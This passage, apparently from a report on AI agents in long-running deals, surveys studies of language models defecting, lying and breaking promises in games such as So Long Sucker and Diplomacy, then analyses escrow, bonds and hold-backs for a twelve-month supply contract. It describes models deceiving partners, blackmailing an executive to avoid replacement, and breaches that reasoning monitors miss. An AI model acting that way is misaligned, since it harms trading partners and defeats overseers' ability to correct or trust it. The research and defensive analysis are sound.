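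Agents that revise their own instructions may learn to mislead others. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models competed for contracts from a simulated client, then revised their own instructions after seeing the result. In a version that permitted deception, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won 12% of its bids before its first revision and 56% after it, and it made false claims more often. The client chose a bidder once and could not punish a lie later, so each contest resembled the last round of a relationship, except that no cooperation had come before it.

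### Defecting because the partner never retaliates

An agent can switch from cooperation to lasting defection for reasons unrelated to the end of the game. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 250 prisoner's dilemma matches against five fixed strategies. Every match lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt always gave a 70% chance of another round. In one match against a partner that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and defected in the remaining 23.

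By round 8, the model had inferred that its partner would cooperate whatever the model did, in which case defecting earns 5 points a round instead of 3. The expected end of the match had not changed since round 7. Over the 50 matches against this partner, the model's average probability for the correct description of its partner rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the next ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.92.

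To see whether the model judged its partner before choosing an action, the researchers interrupted its written reasoning after each sentence and measured how likely it was to name each type of partner and to choose each action. In one round they examined closely, the probability of defection jumped within about five sentences of the model deciding that its partner was an unconditional cooperator. Across all the matches, changes in the model's view of its partner tended to come before changes in its choice. This is better evidence than the model's stated reason alone, although it comes from one fairly small model.

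More reasoning did not always help. Cooperation was the better reply to tit-for-tat, but the model's probability of cooperating fell from 0.71 before it reasoned to 0.35 afterwards. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, it increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as a partner that always defects.

These causes put the partner at risk at different times. A player that defects because the end is near will probably cooperate until then, but one that is testing for weakness may defect as soon as it has enough evidence. An agent that never responds to defection is therefore at risk throughout the match.

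### When the agent itself faces replacement

An agent may learn that its own role is about to end. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described tests in which language models had access to the email of a fictional company. In one test, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive stopped the replacement. In one version that also gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs.

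In these tests, as in late defection, an agent about to lose its role has little future cooperation to protect, so the threat of losing the company's trust may no longer restrain it. But the agent used blackmail to try to prevent its removal, while a supplier that keeps the last prepayment accepts that the relationship is over and takes what it can before leaving.

Conflict over goals is a separate cause, and Anthropic tested it independently of the threat of replacement. Either was enough to make some models act against the company. A model whose goals conflict with the company's has the same reason to act in the second month of a contract as in the twelfth. To find out whether an ending matters, a tester would have to hold the goals fixed and change only the role's end date. The remedies differ too. Taking points away after the last step worked on Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's program because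 it was trying to maximize points, but this might not affect an agent that is trying to stop a decision that conflicts with its goals.

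## Betrayal in alliance games, and whether it can be seen coming

In most of the games discussed so far, players could only choose actions, so a partner who planned to defect late looked just like one who did not. Firms and their agents also exchange messages, and someone planning a betrayal has to keep writing to the victim until it happens. Researchers can use board games about alliances to check whether such messages contain a warning. The players negotiate in words, nothing enforces their agreements, and usually only one of them can win.

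### A game that nobody wins without turning on an ally

Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented the game So Long Sucker in 1950. *So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024) describes its rules. Four players each start with chips of their own color. On each turn, a player puts a chip on a pile and, within limits, chooses who moves next. When a chip lands on another of the same color, the player with that color captures the pile. A player who has to move but has no chips is out unless someone donates one, and the last player left wins.

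Players need deals to make progress. In one example, Yellow is running out of chips, and Red promises to hand over a yellow chip from a pile if Yellow helps Red capture the pile. Yellow has to pass the turn to Red first, and after that nothing forces Red to keep the promise.

In January 2026, a developer who posts as fernando yt had four language models play the game against one another. The table shows the percentage of games each model won, by the number of chips each player started with. Three-chip games lasted about 17 turns and seven-chip games about 55.

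| Model | 3 chips | 5 chips | 7 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 67 | 40 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 9 | 40 | 70 |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

These figures come from a follow-up report. The developer's first report, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, says Gemini won 90% of the seven-chip games and GPT-OSS won 10%. In both reports, Gemini overtook GPT-OSS as games got longer, but the margins differ. All the seven-chip percentages are multiples of ten, so they may come from as few as ten games.

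The two reports also give different totals. The first covers 162 games, of which 146 were between different models and 16 had Gemini playing copies of itself. The follow-up gives a total of 698, although its 146 games between models and 605 games with people add up to 751.

Gemini's most striking tactic was the "alliance bank". It offered to hold an ally's chips for safekeeping, promised to return them once the board was clear, and later announced that the bank had closed. The models could write private notes, and the developer found 107 cases in which a model's notes contradicted its messages to other players. In one, Gemini planned to eliminate Yellow while telling Yellow that they could both win.

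In 16 games between four copies of Gemini, none of the copies mentioned an alliance bank. They took turns and called this a "rotation", a word that appeared 377 times in those games and only 12 times in the games against other models. The developer concludes that Gemini cooperates when it expects cooperation in return and exploits players it considers weak.

The rotation figures are good evidence that Gemini behaved differently with its copies, but the absence of banks is weaker evidence. Gemini's opponents heard about the bank only 23 times in 146 games, and a single scheme could account for several of those mentions. At the same rate per Gemini, 16 games with four Geminis would have produced about ten mentions, perhaps from two or three schemes.

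In the follow-up, people played online against three models at a time and won 535 of 605 completed games, or 88.4%. Equally matched players would each win 25%. Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7% of the time. The developer takes this as a sign that the models' deception works on other models but not on people.

A simpler explanation is that the models played badly. Some people who tried the game reported that the models lost track of the board and missed obvious captures. The models also aimed 86% of their attacks at one another, compared with the roughly 67% expected from random attacks at the start, when two of each model's three opponents were models. A person could therefore win by waiting, without detecting any lies.

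People also finished only about one in ten of the games they opened. The developer argues that losing was not why they quit, since nobody had yet been eliminated in 98% of the games that people abandoned after at least one turn. But a player can be far behind before anyone is eliminated.

A game like this can show whether a model can deceive and how it does so, but not whether it would betray a partner when it had a choice. Only one player can win, everyone knows that, and the players are told to win, so a model that stayed loyal to the end would have misunderstood the game. Both sides of a supply contract, by contrast, can do well by keeping it.

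### When betrayal is only an option

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a conquest game that leaves players more choice. Four players share a map of four regions, and each has a secret pair of regions to capture. Two players whose targets don't overlap can help each other for most of the game, although only the first to finish wins. The researchers ran 82 games, each with one person and three language models, then had models play from the same starting positions without people.

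People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the mixed group of models kept 70.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, but it also sent a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the mixed group. The researchers identified the deception from the reasoning the models wrote before acting. A partner who only counted kept agreements would have rated Gemini the most reliable player and missed how often it misled people about its aims.

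One of their games ended in a clear case of late defection. The model playing Yellow pretended to forgive Blue for an earlier attack, renewed their alliance and used Blue's troops. On turn 17 it betrayed Blue and won, which ended the game before Blue could retaliate.

### Which promises models break in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War. Each season they exchange private messages, then reveal their orders simultaneously. The game uses no dice. An army usually needs support from other units to take a territory, and players often have to get that support from an ally.

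Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, wrote software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy. They used it to track promises by four models over eight games each, with the tracked model always playing France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four kinds. A second copy compared each promise with France's next orders. The table shows the percentage of promises broken.

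| Model | Support | Joint attack | Defense | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 60 | 19 | 10 |
| Mistral Small | 76 | 78 | 29 | 23 |
| Qwen3 | 74 | 62 | 34 | 25 |
| Kimi K2 | 72 | 62 | 49 | 30 |

Each of the four models broke 60% to 78% of its promises to join an attack or support an ally's units, but kept most of its promises to stay neutral. Overall, the models broke between 35% (Gemini) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises.

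Duffy, Paech and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would constrain them the most, but incompetence could produce much the same results. A model keeps a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write a correct order for the right unit in the right season. The researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise and note that the models' support orders were often invalid. The low rates for neutrality and defense are therefore easier to interpret. Kimi K2 broke nearly half its defense promises and Gemini fewer than a fifth. Mistakes in writing orders probably don't explain a gap that size, because the two models were about equally bad at keeping promises of support.

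The judging adds some noise. In a check on 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. The rates are averages over whole games, so they don't show whether the models broke more promises towards the end.

### Plans, announcements and actions

A researcher can tell a planned betrayal from a change of mind only by knowing what the player intended before making the promise. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) recorded this for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. Afterwards, it rated how much it trusted each of the others.

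One of the games is the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth $10 to a diner and costs $8, while the cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Switching to the expensive dish adds $6 to the bill, but the person who orders it pays only $1.20 of that. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one.

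The table gives some results for groups in which every player is the same model. In the public goods game, players pay into a shared fund. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone has to give up a dollar or everyone loses five.

| Game and model | Announcements broken | Share of those planned | Broken in round 1 | Broken in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 97% | over 99% | 90% | 92% |
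| Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 27% | 98% | 100% | 21% |
| Public goods, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 92% | 97% | 5% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 29% | 4% | 10% | 33% |

Across all 18 combinations of game and model, agents broke 49% of their announcements, and 79% of those breaches were already in their private plans. That share varied greatly by game, as GPT-5.2's results show. The planning prompt may have raised it by having agents list their intended action and public statement separately, which could suggest that the two might differ.

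Agents did not break their announcements more often towards the end. On average, they broke 70% of them in round 1, 50% in round 2, 46% in round 9 and 44% in round 10. Shi and colleagues found an increase in only one of the 18 combinations of model and game, GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the rate reached 33% by round 4 and then stayed about level. This is weak evidence about late defection, because the prompts never gave the number of rounds.

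An agent can also break its announcements without betraying anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98% of its announcements by saying it would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which helped everyone. And an agent can announce honestly that it will defect. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both began by promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but by the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, even though both kept earning the $2 that comes from mutual defection.

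The agent that took announcements seriously earned less as a result. A single Llama among four Claudes earned an average of 2 cents a round when it announced first, while the Claudes earned $2.62 each. The gap lasted all ten rounds.

Even if most breaches are planned, reading an agent's reasoning may not be enough to catch them in time. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a public promise in a single-round game and let them choose an action. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of cases, and most of the models usually did so without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking it. The researchers had written the promises, so the models may not have treated them as binding. Even so, a monitor looking for words like "betray" would have missed most of these cases.

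### What people write before they betray an ally

Players normally see only the messages their partners send them. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) looked for warning signs in 145,000 messages from 249 online Diplomacy games between people. In one game, Germany proposed a joint campaign to Austria. Austria called it "a perfect plan", thanked Germany warmly and immediately invaded German territory.

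The researchers defined friends by their actions, as two players who had supported each other over at least three seasons. A betrayal was a friendship that ended with at least two hostile acts, and the betrayer was whoever attacked first. The researchers matched each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar stage of the game, that never ended this way. They then compared the messages from both groups, leaving out any sent after the last friendly act.

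In lasting friendships, the two players wrote in much the same way. In the doomed ones, their messages were out of balance:

- The future betrayer was more positive than the victim and than players in lasting friendships.
- The future victim used more words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter".
- The betrayer was slightly the more polite of the two over the friendship as a whole, but became less polite as the betrayal approached.
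- The victim became more polite towards the end and made more requests.

Some of the best signs of an imminent betrayal were in the victim's own messages. Perhaps a betrayer who knows the alliance will end has little to say about its future, which leaves the planning to the victim. Niculae and colleagues also suggest that constant plans and requests put pressure on a friendship and may help to end it.

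These differences are averages, and they predict individual cases poorly. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict from one season's messages whether a friendship would end in betrayal. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common answer.

They say this is better than the players managed, but the comparison is unfair to the players. A friendship entered the data only if the victim was still cooperating just before the attack, so anyone who saw a betrayal coming and struck first, or quietly stopped helping, could not be counted as a victim who foresaw it. The study therefore doesn't show how often people see betrayal coming.

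Predicting the timing was also hard. Among friendships that ended in betrayal, 14% of the seasons came just before the end. The scores for this second test imply that only about one warning in four or five was right, compared with one in seven for random warnings.

### What such a warning is worth

The results of the first test are consistent with a detector that flags about 57% of seasons from friendships that end in betrayal and wrongly flags about 43% of seasons from lasting ones. How much an agent should worry about a warning depends on how likely betrayal already was. In the Diplomacy data, 35% of friendships that had lasted two seasons ended, compared with 23% of those with ten or more seasons of mutual help.

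If 23 of 100 partners will betray, the detector flags 13 of them, along with 33 of the 77 honest partners. So 13 of the 46 partners it flags, or 28%, are betrayers. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| Chance of betrayal beforehand | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| 15% | 19% | 12% |
| 23% | 28% | 18% |
| 35% | 42% | 29% |

Suppose an agent gains £1,000 if a deal goes well and loses £5,000 if the partner betrays it. It should break off when the chance of betrayal is above one in six, or about 17%. If the chance was 5% before the detector was used, the agent should carry on whether or not it gets a warning. If the chance was 23% or 35%, it should break off either way. Of the four cases in the table, the detector changes the decision only at 15%, where the agent was already close to undecided.

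Even there, the warning adds little. With a 15% chance of betrayal, an agent that ignores warnings earns £100 on average. An agent that breaks off after every warning earns £162, but it also drops 43% of its honest partners. An agent that knew its partner's intentions for certain would earn £850.

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If an agent ran this detector on each month's messages for a year, and the detector's errors were independent, it would have a 99.9% chance of flagging an honest partner at least once. Combining the evidence from all twelve months before deciding would work better, but the detector may make similar errors each month with the same partner, so twelve months of messages could provide much less evidence than twelve independent tests.

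The cues may also not apply to language models. Many models write politely and positively whatever they are about to do, and a firm that knew about the cues could tell its agent to keep discussing next year's plans.

### Looking at the offer as well as the words

Newer detectors also consider what each side stands to gain. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used 12 Diplomacy games in which people had marked their own lies, 842 out of 17,289 messages. Their program turns a proposal into concrete moves and uses Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta, to estimate how good each outcome would be for each player. It then calculates three quantities:

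- "bait" is how much the recipient would gain by accepting the proposal if the sender kept to it,
- "switch" is how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it,
- "edge" is how much the sender would gain if the recipient did as asked and the sender followed a different plan.

A supplier's offer of a 20% discount for paying six months in advance has all three. The discount is the bait, the buyer could lose the whole prepayment, and the supplier could keep it.

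The program combines these values with the text of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, 95% of its warnings were right. A language model asked to spot deception on its own flagged almost half of all messages, so most of its warnings must have been wrong. The program's impressive 95% covers only the messages it flagged. A detector that gave 20 warnings and got 19 right would reach the same figure while missing 61 of the 80 lies. Lies in Diplomacy are also about the next move, whereas a supplier who plans to leave in December may write nothing false until November, so a lie detector might not give any earlier warning.

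An agent also has to know what to do with a warning. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had one language model try to sell another a used car with a hidden defect. A third model compared the seller's private reasoning with its messages and alerted the buyer to any concealment. The alerts made buyers walk away more often, but less capable buyers still often accepted a bad deal. Such a monitor needs access to the other side's reasoning, which a trading partner is unlikely to provide.

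In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model agents negotiated repeatedly in a group that included a covert adversary. Agents that kept a running score of their trust in each of the others identified the adversary within a few games, but did not always make full use of what they learned. Because such a score is based on past conduct, it gives no warning of a supplier who behaves well until the final payment. A buyer has more to gain from limiting how much the supplier can take.

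## Protecting an agent in a twelve-month supply contract

In a constructed example, a buyer's agent signs a twelve-month contract and pays the supplier £100 at the start of each month for goods that arrive at the end of it. The goods cost the supplier £70 and are worth £130 to the buyer, so each side gains £30 a month when the supplier delivers. If the supplier keeps a payment and sends nothing, the buyer stops paying and the two never trade again. Going to court would cost more than the sum in dispute. Both sides know that month 12 is the last.

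### Which months are at risk

A supplier that keeps a payment without delivering the goods saves the £70 they would have cost, but loses £30 of profit in each later month of the contract.

| Month | Gain from keeping the payment | Profit still to come | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | £70 | £90 | none |
| 10 | £70 | £60 | £10 |
| 11 | £70 | £30 | £40 |
| 12 | £70 | £0 | £70 |

Only in months 10, 11 and 12 does a selfish supplier earn more by defaulting, which means keeping the buyer's money without delivering, than by completing the contract. If it is certain that the buyer will keep paying, it does best to default in month 12, which brings its total for the year to £430, compared with £360 for completing the contract. Defaulting in month 10 would bring £370, but a supplier that suspects the buyer of planning to stop early has a reason to take that smaller sum.

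A buyer that prepays in month 12 gains £30 if the supplier delivers and loses £100 if it doesn't, so the buyer should prepay only if it is at least 77% sure of delivery (100/130). Few strangers are that reliable in a last round. Even in Mao and colleagues' unusually cooperative population, only about 40% of players were lasting cooperators. The agent therefore needs a way to make delivery worthwhile even for a selfish supplier.

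### The no-defection condition

A selfish supplier has no reason to default in a given month if

gain from defecting now ≤ money held back + expected future profit + cost of a damaged reputation.

The money held back is whatever the supplier would forfeit by defaulting. Expected future profit is the profit from the rest of the contract, plus the profit from a renewal multiplied by the chance of renewal. The last term is the profit the supplier would lose from other customers. In the example, the left side is always £70, and without a renewal the future profit in month *t* is £30 × (12 − *t*).

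The condition has to hold in every month, and the agent should check month 12 first. In month 11, the £30 of future profit deters the supplier from defecting only if the supplier expects the buyer to pay for month 12. Otherwise the supplier has a reason to defect in month 11, which in turn weakens the deterrent in earlier months.

All the amounts on the right are the supplier's own estimates, which the buyer may not know. A supplier close to bankruptcy expects little future profit and has little use for a good reputation, so two of the three terms shrink just when a default is most likely. The third, money that someone else already holds, still deters default as long as the supplier or its creditors would want it back.

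### Paying less in advance

Suppose the agent prepays only part of the £100 and pays the rest on delivery. A supplier that keeps a prepayment of *x* and sends nothing gains *x* − 30 compared with delivering. That gain must not exceed the supplier's profit from later months, so the largest safe prepayment is £90 in month 10, £60 in month 11 and £30 in month 12. The supplier is indifferent at those amounts, and prepaying a pound less gives it a reason to deliver.

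The weakness is that the buyer now owes £70 after the last delivery, when it no longer needs the supplier. A selfish buyer would keep the money, so the supplier now bears the risk. The supplier may also be unable to buy £70 worth of materials with £30. Having a third party hold the £70 in escrow until the goods arrive can solve the first problem, but the supplier would still have to finance its materials.

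With smaller deliveries, neither party has to trust the other as much. If they divide each of the last three months into four deliveries at £25 each, a supplier that keeps one payment without delivering gains £17.50 but loses £7.50 of profit on each remaining delivery. The last three deliveries are still at risk, as the last three months were before, but the buyer can lose £25 instead of £100. Shipping will cost somewhat more.

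### Hold-backs and bonds

In a hold-back, the agent withholds £10 from each of seven payments and releases the £70 after the last delivery. A supplier that takes the month 12 payment without delivering then saves £70 and forfeits £70. Withholding £10 from an eighth payment would make delivering £10 better for the supplier. The agent can withhold from any seven payments, but choosing the last seven leaves the supplier short of money for less time.

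The £70 hold-back is 5.8% of the £1,200 contract. That is normal in the building trade, where Americans call the practice retainage. Walker, Katok and Shachat, in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Procurement Contracts with Retainage*, give a typical range of 3% to 10% of the price. At 3%, or £36, the hold-back would cover the shortfall in month 10 but not in months 11 or 12.

A buyer that holds the £70 itself is tempted to keep it. Walker and colleagues describe a Californian school district that withheld more than half a million dollars from a builder. The builder won the dispute, but it took years. They also cite a consultation for the British government which found that hold-backs were commonly paid late or not at all. It is often hard to tell whether a buyer is cheating, because the parties can honestly disagree about whether the work is complete.

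The supplier's fear of losing the money also weakens the deterrent. If it thinks there is only an 80% chance of getting the hold-back after honest delivery, £70 deters it no more than £56 it was sure to get back. To restore the full deterrent, the agent would have to withhold £87.50, and the supplier, expecting to lose £17.50 of that on average, would want about £1.50 a month more for the goods. If the supplier is sure the buyer will keep the money, no hold-back deters it.

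Walker and colleagues tested this in a laboratory market. Suppliers bid for a contract, and the lowest bidder won and chose the quality of its work. The buyer then decided how much of the hold-back to release. The hold-back could reduce cheating by sellers if there was enough trust in buyers, although in theory it should not have improved quality, because selfish buyers would release nothing. It also raised bids, and large hold-backs discouraged some suppliers from bidding.

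A third party should therefore hold the money. An escrow operator can disappear with everyone's deposits, as Evolution's did, so a bank or law firm that the parties can sue is safer than an anonymous platform. Before month 1, the parties should also agree on a clear rule that the holder will use to decide whether the goods arrived.

A bond works the same way, except that the supplier puts down the £70 at the start, so the agent is protected from the first month. At 10% interest, tying up £70 for a year costs the supplier £7, a small part of its £360 profit. But a new supplier may not have the cash, and might find it easier to accept a hold-back from its earnings.

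Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, show how much the size of a bond matters. An investor could keep 2 units or hand them to a second player, for whom they became 8. The second player then either split the 8 equally or kept everything, and so gained 4 by cheating. In some versions, the second player could first put down a bond of 3 or 6, which they would lose if they cheated. The table gives results over ten rounds, with a different partner in each.

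| Bond | Investors who invested | Second players who then shared |
|---|---|---|
| No bond possible | 40% | 41% |
| 3, when 3 was the maximum | 59% | 39% |
| 6 | 92% | 97% |

A bond of 6 exceeds the gain from cheating, and 170 of the 175 players who posted one and received an investment shared the proceeds. A bond of 3 made investors more trusting, but their partners were no more honest than players with no bond available. An investor needs a 50% chance that the partner will share to break even, so those who relied on the small bond lost money on average. In the supply contract, a supplier who posted a £50 bond would still gain £20 by defaulting in month 12, so the agent shouldn't treat the offer of one as proof of good faith.

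The computer in this experiment recorded whether a player had shared, so nobody could dispute the outcome. Forfeited bonds were not paid to anyone, which removes any reason for the buyer to invent a complaint but leaves a buyer with a genuine complaint uncompensated. A £70 bond paid to the buyer is enough to deter default but does not cover the £100 prepayment.

Employers use a similar arrangement when they promise higher wages later to workers who keep their jobs. In an experiment reported in *Deferred Compensation and Gift Exchange* (Huck, Seltzer and Wallace, 2004), deferred pay increased effort, and workers chose the most profitable effort for the wages on offer about 70% of the time. Firms that hesitated to defer pay learned that it was worthwhile. But deferred wages, like hold-backs, depend on the payer keeping its promise, so the published version, *Deferred Compensation in Multiperiod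 Labor Contracts* (2011), compares firms that can bind themselves to pay, firms that cannot, and firms that can only build a reputation for paying.

### A chance of renewal

A second twelve-month contract would be worth £360 to the supplier. The condition holds in month 12 only if the chance of renewal is at least 70/360, or about 0.2. If each later contract could be renewed with the same probability, the supplier would have more than £360 at stake, and a chance of 0.16 would be enough.

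A buyer that will need more goods anyway loses nothing by renewing. But renewal only postpones the end, and once the supplier learns that there will be no further contract, the last three months are at risk again. The agent can wait until after the month 12 delivery to decide whether to renew, so that the supplier never knows during a month that it is the last. This works only if renewal is a real possibility, since suppliers would soon learn to ignore hints of renewal from a buyer that never renews.

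Delaying the decision does not help against a supplier that privately plans to close, because the supplier knows its chance of renewal is zero while the buyer still puts it at 0.2. An agent that can't check its supplier's plans should therefore use renewal in addition to a hold-back, not instead of one. For example, with £40 held back and a true renewal chance of 0.1, the supplier has £76 at stake in month 12. If it is secretly closing, it has only £40 at stake, and the agent is again exposed to defection.

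### A reputation that outlasts the contract

A supplier that defaults on this contract can also lose other customers. If it would lose one worth £30 a month for three months, that £90 loss is enough to deter a default in month 12. For this to work, the other customer has to hear about the default, believe it, and know that it is dealing with the same supplier.

The last requirement limits how much protection a reputation can provide. If the supplier can replace its identity for £20, including the sales it loses while it is unknown, a bad reputation cannot cost it more than £20. The other £50 has to come from a hold-back or a bond. A buyer could ask newcomers for the full £70 and accept less from suppliers with a long record, which is a milder version of the "dues" that Friedman and Resnick studied.

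Identities for AI agents are currently very easy to get. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for agents that have never dealt with one another. It uses public registers on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. One register is for identities, one for client feedback, and one for independent checks of an agent's work. The standard does not cover payments.

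Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined use of the standard on three blockchains up to May 2026. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working service. The register for independent checks was not yet operating on any of the three.

The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. An agent's owner cannot rate it from the same account, but reviewers do not have to show they bought anything. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as members of coordinated groups of fake accounts. Without the flagged reviewers' feedback, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base would have no valid feedback left. Some flags may be wrong, but even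 a much lower share of fake reviews would make the scores unreliable.

Identities under this standard are also transferable, so a supplier could buy one with a good record shortly before asking for prepayment. Destroying a reputation is cheap too, so a dishonest buyer could threaten a supplier with false reviews to get out of paying. For now, the agent should count such a rating as close to zero in the no-defection condition. An identity tied to a registered company with a long trading history would be worth more, because its owner can't replace it for a few cents.

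### What payment standards provide

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) observes that transactions with AI agents still have no standard method of settlement. In most cases the user pays in advance and bears the risk, as the buyer does in the example. Some of the researchers work for companies in this business, so they have an interest in describing such a gap, but the standards discussed below do leave it open.

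AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers authorization. A user signs a "mandate" for a purchase or, if the agent will act alone, signs limits on the purchase. The seller and the payment companies check the mandate and return signed receipts. A principal could use such limits to stop its agent from prepaying more than £30 in month 12. The records would also help in a dispute by proving what each side approved, though not that the goods arrived. AP2 leaves dispute resolution to others and provides no escrow or hold-back.

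*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an escrow for individual jobs. The client deposits the payment and names an evaluator at the start. After the supplier submits its work, the evaluator either approves it, which releases the payment to the supplier, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the buyer's agent set up one such job for each month, a supplier that sent nothing would get nothing, so the buyer would be protected against the supplier's defection in all twelve months.

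The evaluator now has to be trustworthy. The draft allows the buyer to be the evaluator, so a selfish buyer can take the month 12 goods, reject them and get its £100 back. The evaluator's decision is final, with no arbitration. An evaluator can also favor the buyer by doing nothing, because after the deadline anyone can trigger a refund, even if the supplier has submitted its work.

An independent evaluator is safer, but the no-defection condition applies to it too. A supplier that has sent nothing gains £70 more from a false approval than from delivering honestly, and a buyer that has received the goods gains £100 from a false rejection. Either could offer a bribe of up to the amount it would gain. The evaluator should therefore have more than £100 to lose, in future fees or its own deposit. An evaluator that handles hundreds of contracts has more future fees to protect, but it could also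 collect more bribes at once if it planned to close.

Software can check some kinds of work without a human judge. *Verified Commerce for Agent Protocols (VCAP)*, an individual proposal to the body that sets internet standards, would release escrow automatically once independent programs verify the result. This works better for code that must pass a set of tests than for a pallet of goods, whose quality somebody has to inspect.

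Escrow alone is also not enough if the supplier needs the buyer's money to do the work. For these cases, Hua and colleagues suggest an underwriter, who promises to compensate the buyer and may require collateral from the supplier. If the chance of default in month 12 is 10%, insuring the £100 costs at least £10, a third of the buyer's gain from that month. At 30%, it would cost the whole gain. Insurance by itself doesn't make the supplier more likely to deliver, so the collateral matters as much as the promise to pay.

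### Four mechanisms tested on language models

The remedies above assume that the other side responds to incentives, and language models do not always do so. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms for getting language models to cooperate. It tested six model versions, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. Every model had instructions to maximize its own points.

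Under "repetition", the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round. Under "reputation", they changed partners but saw each new partner's recent history. Under "mediation", players could let a third party act for them according to a published rule, such as cooperating only if everyone had delegated. Under "contracts", they could agree to pay each other amounts that depended on what each did. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

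In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and the partner got nothing. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points, like a bond that goes to the victim. A lone defector then ends up with 1 point and the partner with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the more successful models.

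| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the partner's history only | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories too | 23% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediation worked best, and they are particularly useful near the end of a relationship because they change what a player gains in the current round. Repetition works only when players expect further rounds, and its score comes from matches without a known last round. Varying the probability of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to cooperation under repetition, so the models were probably not weighing future profit as closely as the no-defection condition assumes. This is another reason for an agent to rely more on escrow than on the prospect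 of renewal.

The poor result for reputation may be partly due to how the models interpreted histories. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. A supplier's agent that behaved this way would give its customers little reason to keep a clean record.

The 80% for contracts is probably higher than an agent could expect in practice, because the software enforced every agreement perfectly and everyone could see what each player had done. The models also had trouble writing good contracts for the trust game, the closest of the four to prepaying a supplier. Most models' proposals made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude's. Yet Claude earned only 56% on average under contracts while Gemini without reasoning earned 114%, which is possible because payments can shift points between players.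 Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous. A principal should therefore check how its agent's contract divides the gains, as well as whether it prevents default.

### Stopping before the supplier does

An agent that fears a default in month 12 could defect first by refusing to pay. Refusing is the better choice if no other protection is available and the agent is less than 77% sure of delivery, the threshold for prepaying in month 12. Warning signs in the supplier's messages would rarely be enough to decide whether to refuse, since those researchers have tested in the game Diplomacy change the probability by only a few percentage points.

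Stopping earlier costs more. If the agent refuses to pay from month 10 and the supplier was a conditional cooperator, the buyer loses £90 of its own gains and the supplier loses £90 of profit. The supplier is also very unlikely to renew. If there was a 0.2 chance of a second contract, also worth £360 to the buyer, the buyer loses another £72 in expected value.

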